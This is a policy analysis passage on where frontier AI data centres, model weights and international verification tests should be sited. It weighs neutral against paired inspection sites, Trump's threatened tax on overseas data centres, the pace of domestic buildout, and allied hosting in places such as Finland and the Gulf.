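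A neutral host can still be unsafe. In 2020 journalists revealed that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold rigged encryption machines to governments around the world. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry found that Swiss intelligence had known since 1993. Either rival could also threaten a small host with tariffs or sanctions, and the host might be unable to defend the facility, as the Gulf states found with Amazon's data centres. In January 2022 Kazakhstan asked for troops from a Russian-led alliance to help suppress unrest. If it had been hosting American model weights then, the US government would have been very worried about who was guarding them.

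The alternative is a pair of sites, one in each rival's territory. American weights would stay in the United States, where China would test them on Chinese machines in a building guarded by Americans. Chinese weights would stay in China under the same arrangement, with the roles reversed. No third country would have to provide security or be given any information. If the Americans broke into the Chinese machines, China could retaliate against the American machines on its soil.

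At a paired site, the state under inspection has far more opportunity to tamper with the machines and fake a good result. It might also steal the test questions just before leaving the agreement. At a neutral site the machines are probably safer from tampering, but a successful spy could get both rivals' weights.

Paired sites therefore look better for an agreement between two major powers. A country can keep its own inspectors beside its machines and write new test questions if the old ones are stolen, but it cannot undo the theft of its weights. A neutral site makes more sense for an agreement among many countries, most of which could not staff a site in every other member country. Both kinds of site could also coexist, because running a single model takes only a few dozen chips. The neutral site could handle older models and disputes about results, where a leak would do less damage.

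These designs for testing a rival's model come from researchers rather than governments, though ARIA, a British government research funding agency, commissioned some of the underlying work, Aarne and Petrie's series. The commentator tomsmilton argues in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification* that the British government should make AI verification its next priority after AISI. The European Union's planned gigafactories are a government project for shared computing, but they would pool chips among allies, who have much less need to hide their models from one another.

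## Should frontier facilities be kept at home?

At a White House press conference on 20 November 2026, President Trump said that the United States would not allow its companies to build data centres in other countries. He added that companies "can" do so, but "we're going to put a tremendous tax on them", which, taken literally, describes a tax rather than a ban. Mollman (2026), in *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas*, reports that Trump did not explain how the tax would work or when it might start, and that he had not yet discussed it with his officials.

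Trump's main reason was that China "will take all of them". Tom's Hardware's *Trump wants to ban US companies from building overseas data centers* suggests he may have been thinking of Chinese companies that rent computing from foreign data centres. If so, a ban on American building is an odd remedy, because the export rule of 16 November already limits such renting at foreign sites but does not cover a Chinese company that rents machines in Virginia. According to The Vanguard USA, Trump also compared data centres with chipmaking, which he said America had let go abroad with "very destructive" results.

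Trump singled out a project in Finland, where Google plans to invest €13 billion at four sites. He had already objected to it in September, as STT's *Trump* (2026) reported. Finland's prime minister, Petteri Orpo, said the next day that he was not "very worried", as Suopanki's *Pääministeri Orpo ei usko Googlen vetäytyvän Suomen-investoinneista Trumpin vuoksi* (2026) reported. TechRadar's *'We're going to keep it all in this country'* adds that Meta and Anthropic have plans in Canada, which a tax could also affect.

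As Bragg (2026) points out in *Trump floats taxing U.S. companies constructing data centers overseas*, only Congress can impose federal taxes. Democrats will control both houses from January. Some of them might support taxing technology companies, but a tax on building data centres overseas would push more of them into American towns that have just voted against them. The president could probably make more use of export controls. Without asking Congress, BIS could require a licence for advanced chips going to Finland, as it did in November for Indonesia and four other countries, but it would have a hard time justifying the requirement for Finland.

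No order, bill or tax rate seems to have followed by the end of November. Trump also did not say whether the tax would apply in Abu Dhabi, where four months earlier his Commerce Department had made it much easier for American companies to install chips.

### The argument for staying at home

There is a better case for keeping frontier facilities in the United States than the one Trump made. It has four premises:

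1. In a crisis, the state that controls the territory gets its way.
2. Developers cannot secure foreign sites well enough.
3. The United States can build enough at home, and soon enough.
4. Refusing to build abroad will not hand those markets to rivals.

The premises about crises and security are reasons to want facilities at home. The other two are reasons to think America can keep them there without giving up computing capacity or customers. If those two are wrong, Washington has to choose between that loss and risky sites abroad.

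### Crises and security

A host state can cut power to a data centre on its territory or send in the police, which the home state cannot do there. One objection is that the US government can exert control without holding the territory. In June 2026 it made Anthropic withdraw two models worldwide by sending one letter, and a host that seized an American cluster would soon need American help to keep it running.

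But these powers only let the United States deny the machines to someone else. If the Pentagon needed a cluster in Abu Dhabi during a war and the Emiratis had switched it off, the United States could not use export controls to switch it back on. The premise is sound for a government that wants to use the machines itself. How much it matters depends on how much computing is in the host country, since a developer with 2% of its compute there could replace it in about eleven days.

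Defenders of foreign sites can point out that spies also steal from American companies in America. Phillips-Robins and colleagues add that a network of facilities across allied countries is more resilient than any single point of failure. This is true of computing capacity, but spreading model weights across more sites makes them less secure, since each extra copy is another target. A foreign site is also exposed to the host's own intelligence service and, in the Gulf, to Iranian drones that could not reach Virginia.

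Whether a foreign site is secure enough depends on the model inside it. Foreign sites are not secure enough for the few models whose theft would be a disaster, but they are for most of what data centres do, including nearly all the work that customers pay for today.

### Can America build enough in time?

The best evidence on building speed is a June 2026 Carnegie Endowment model by Phillips-Robins and colleagues. It assumes that a large cloud company builds the same 100-megawatt site on empty land in each of ten countries, fills it with Nvidia GB200 chips and replaces them every four years. Each chip initially rents for $10 an hour and is in use 70% of the time. The model discounts future earnings by about 6% a year. It averages two cases, one in which the company burns gas on site until it gets a grid connection and one in which it waits for the grid.

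A data centre takes about 22 months to go from approval to its first running chips in the UAE and 24 in the United States, compared with 34 in Britain, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. The American figure draws on Epoch AI's records of 20 projects, which averaged 13 months with on-site power and 25 months with a grid connection. The paper raises these to 18 and 30, partly because grid queues are growing and the records may over-represent unusually fast projects. There is much less evidence for other countries. The estimate of 39 months for grid-connected sites in India, for example, relies mainly on two projects by one company. The paper rates confidence in its American estimates as moderate to high and in the others as moderate to low.

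The model assumes the same revenue everywhere, so a country's rank depends mostly on speed. Before the war, a site in the UAE was worth 3.5% more than an American one. Finland, Canada and India came after the United States, and Germany came last. A one-year delay would take about 5.5% off the value of the American site and drop it to fifth place, so sites in Finland, Canada and India must be worth at least 94% as much as the American one. These differences are small. A 5% rise in revenue would add about 8.5% to a site's value, more than twice the UAE's lead over the United States.

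On these figures America can build at home about as fast as anyone. However, the 24 months leave out the time a developer spends getting land and planning permission before construction, and local opponents can do the most damage during that earlier stage.

Those opponents did very well in 2026. Bragg cites a count by Ballotpedia, an election reference site, in which voters favoured limits on data centres in 52 of 53 ballot measures across 13 states. IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Wants To Ban Us Firms From Building Overseas Data Centres* (2026) gives 53 of 54, also from Ballotpedia, so the count may have grown by one. Such measures tend to reach the ballot where people are already angry, so they overstate opposition nationwide. Opinion polls show milder opposition. Fakti.bg's *Trump threatens ‘huge tax’ on data centers abroad* reports an Associated Press poll in which about six in ten Americans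 supported limiting the number of new data centres. In a separate survey, about three-quarters of voters opposed a new one in their own community. According to Tom's Hardware, the number of American moratoriums on data centres has passed 500.

Electricity is the other constraint. Connecting a new power source to the American grid took five years on average in 2023, up from less than two in the early 2000s. Large transformers take more than two years to arrive, and one of the biggest gas turbine makers has sold out through 2028. Phillips-Robins and colleagues conclude that the United States "cannot build the AI future alone".

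Both problems have decent answers. Developers can pay communities to accept their facilities, and Trump has urged Americans to demand such payments. New York State has recommended that towns ask for $1 million of community investment per megawatt, or $100 million for a 100-megawatt site. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put the cost of a three-month delay at $178 million, so paying should be worthwhile for a developer if it prevents such a delay. But money won't persuade everyone, particularly people who dislike AI itself.

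Flexible power use would help with the grid. The International Energy Agency estimates that if data centres cut their demand just 1% of the time, the American and European grids could take about 110 gigawatts more data centre capacity. On 19 November the Senate passed a bipartisan bill to speed up permits for power plants and transmission lines and to make data centres pay for the power and grid upgrades they need. The bill now goes to the House, according to Associated Press' *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries*.

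Keeping everything at home would also add relatively little to the American buildout. Epoch AI expects AI data centres to use more than 100 gigawatts worldwide by 2030. If today's shares held, about 72 gigawatts would be in the United States, and American companies would run roughly another 10 gigawatts abroad. Bringing that capacity home would make the American buildout about 14% bigger. That is a real burden on a strained grid, but if America can supply the 72 gigawatts, it can probably supply the other 10 a little later.

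Foreign sites also face delays, and a company that leaves Ohio because of local opposition may meet it again in Muhos, Finland. Freedom Bunker's *In Massive Blow To Google, Trump Threatens “Tremendous Tax”* (2026), a reposted article, reports that Finnish regulators ordered Google to stop work at two of its four sites in the country. Police are investigating whether Google's Finnish subsidiary broke environmental law at one of them, where it felled more than 250,000 trees before completing the required impact studies. The inquiry is expected to run into 2027, according to ChannelNews' *Enquête pénale en cours contre Google en Finlande* (2026).

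The third premise is probably true for the next few years, but only narrowly. If local votes add a year to the typical American project, the premise becomes false for any company in a close race.

### Would rivals take the market?

Some customers need computing nearby or in their own country. Reuters' *Trump says US to penalize firms building data centers abroad* (2026) gives payment processing as an example of work for which a distant server would be too slow. Tom's Hardware warns that American companies could lose these customers.

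The best reply is that Chinese companies can't supply them either. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that China will make only 1–2% as many AI chips as the United States in 2026, and it wants those for itself. A French bank that lost its American cloud provider would wait a long time for a Chinese replacement.

However, the rival could be a European or Gulf company rather than a Chinese one. Such a company can buy Nvidia's chips and build the data centre itself, as Aker and Nscale are doing near Narvik. Microsoft only rents computing there, so it might escape a tax on building abroad. Unless the tax also covered renting, American companies could keep serving foreign customers from foreign-owned data centres. The machines would still be abroad, but Washington would have less legal power over them, because much of its power abroad comes from American ownership and operation.

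Customers could also replace the American model rather than the data centre. A hospital in Lyon can run a published Chinese model on American chips in a French data centre, and once the staff are used to that model, an American developer will find it hard to win the hospital back.

Large countries would be the first to leave American providers. UA.News' *EU states show differing reliance on US cloud services* reports that Finnish researchers studied government websites in 158 countries and found that American cloud companies hosted 78.5% of Malta's national services but only 2.9% of Germany's. Vili Lehdonvirta, one of the researchers, thinks big countries have home markets large enough to support alternatives. Hosting websites is far easier than running frontier models, so Germany could not switch as easily for AI. But a European law under negotiation may require public bodies to consider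 European suppliers for sensitive work, and an American refusal to build in Europe would greatly strengthen those suppliers' case.

The fourth premise therefore fails for customers who need local computing. It is much more plausible for other customers, who can use a model hosted in Virginia without noticing a difference.

### Allies, partners and hosts

Phillips-Robins and colleagues want the United States to build with other democracies in a loose, informal network. Canada has hydroelectric power, northern Europe has cool weather and wind, and Australia has sun. Spreading sites among friendly countries would also spread the political burden, so that no country's voters felt they were carrying all of it. Members would fast-track each other's investments, and American export rules would favour them, as the AI Diffusion Rule did in 2025. (Phillips-Robins advised the commerce secretary whose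 department wrote that rule.) They say they aim to keep the buildout centred in the democratic world, not to speed it up overall. They fear that authoritarian hosts would use AI for repression and hide accidents.

*The Answer to America’s Data Center Problem* (Duncan, Constant and colleagues, including Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS, 2026) also recommends global partnerships. It adds that companies and politicians must rebuild trust in AI at home to keep America's edge over China.

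The coalition's weakness is that most of its members build slowly. All of Europe's major publicly known AI data centres together appear to have less computing power than one Amazon site in Indiana. Britain and Germany take much longer to build data centres than the United States does, so for now they can relieve American shortages only a little. Allies also have reason to doubt that Washington will keep its side of the bargain, because they lost Fable 5 in June and the president threatened Google's plans in Finland in November.

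Those who prefer *willing partners*, democratic or not, point to what the Gulf states can supply now. Gulf governments can order state utilities to serve data centres first, and their countries are within reach of customers in Europe, Africa and the Middle East. The Commerce Department has presented the Abu Dhabi campus as a regional base for American cloud companies. On this view, the United States does better by supplying the Gulf, with conditions on security and customers, than by staying away.

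This position depends on its conditions, and the July 2026 rule dropped many of them for the UAE. The Gulf countries also could not host most of the world's AI. Running 100 gigawatts of data centres all year would take about 876 terawatt-hours, more than all the electricity these countries produced in 2023. The planned five-gigawatt campus is feasible, and would use about 44 terawatt-hours a year.

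The war makes the Gulf less attractive. In Carnegie's short-war scenario, a site in the UAE is worth 1.7% less than an American one. If the war delayed construction by a year, raised building costs by 20% and added annual insurance costs of 1% of capital spending, the gap would be 7.8%. Even that may be optimistic, since the paper also cites an estimate of $5 million for $100 million of war cover, or 5%. If that buys only a year's protection, insurance would cost five times as much as in the worse scenario.

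Phillips-Robins and colleagues object that America has spent heavily to bring chipmaking back from one dangerous region and should not send its data centres to another. Trump said something similar about chips, although he concluded that data centres should not go to Finland either.

Host states have their own interests, which an expert group commissioned by Finland's foreign ministry set out on 30 November. Its chairman, Patrik Gayer, works for NestAI, a Finnish defence AI company. The group wants Finland to do more than provide sites for data centres. 何 reports that companies have started or planned more than €67 billion of data centres there, with most of the investment American-led. The group would have companies compete for land by promising research centres and jobs, and would ask the other Nordic countries to set the same minimum so that no country undercuts the rest. It opposes using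 cheap electricity to attract companies.

Demokraatti's *Tuore tekoälyraportti kehottaa Suomea valmistelemaan 50 aluetta datakeskushankkeille* (2026) describes a plan for Finland to prepare 50 sites of different sizes for data centres. The goal is to supply power within six months and lease the sites for 30 years. If Finland could do that, it could ask a high price, because data centre companies value speed most. But if the sites averaged 100 megawatts, they would need five gigawatts, more than the country's five nuclear reactors produce.

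The group also wants computing that Finland controls, including shared secure capacity with other states near Russia, some of it underground. Sensibly, it does not recommend training a large general-purpose model. Finland would still depend on Nvidia and TSMC for the chips in any new machines.

Some host controls are already planned in Finland. One proposed law would rank requests for grid connections by purpose and flexibility instead of order of arrival, according to Hannes Snellman's *Finland’s Data Center Regulatory Landscape* (2026), a law firm's note of 1 December. Another would create a national register of data centres from April 2027. Operators would have to report who owns a site and what it is for, but the authority could not use the register to refuse a project.

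### Training, inference, weights and tests

Training belongs at home for now. It doesn't need to be near customers, a frontier run needs one very large cluster that is hard to replace, and the staff know research secrets and have access to the weights. The reason to train abroad is speed. A year's delay costs a site about 5.5% of its value, so on money alone a company should accept up to a 5.5% chance of completely losing a foreign site that could open a year sooner. Hardly any country can offer that. Even before the war, the UAE could offer a site only two months sooner. If American projects slow down badly, a secure site in Canada or Finland would be better than waiting, provided the developer doesn't put most of its capacity there.

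*Inference for local users* should mostly run where the users are, if they need it nearby or their law requires it. Developers would lose the most customers by keeping this work at home, and a host that closes one inference site does limited damage. The developer can also choose a model whose theft it could tolerate. A general tax on data centres abroad would fall heavily on this work. Inference that can tolerate a slight delay can stay in Texas.

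Stored frontier weights should stay at home, and keeping them there has almost no downside. They fit on a few disks, which need no new power line, and no foreign customer needs the backup copy. A developer worried about fire or flood can keep a second copy in another American state. Trump's tax would not keep weights at home, because it concerns buildings. Now that the AI Diffusion Rule's control on weights is gone, a developer could build all its data centres in America and still send its newest model to a rented rack in another country.

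Testing takes little power and earns little revenue, so the premises about building and markets hardly apply. The weights can usually stay in America while foreign testers connect remotely or visit. But a government that tests only on the developer's machines has to trust the developer, which a rival government won't do. For classified tests by an ally, or checks on an agreement with China, it may be worth the risk of keeping a copy of the weights in a guarded room abroad for a few weeks.
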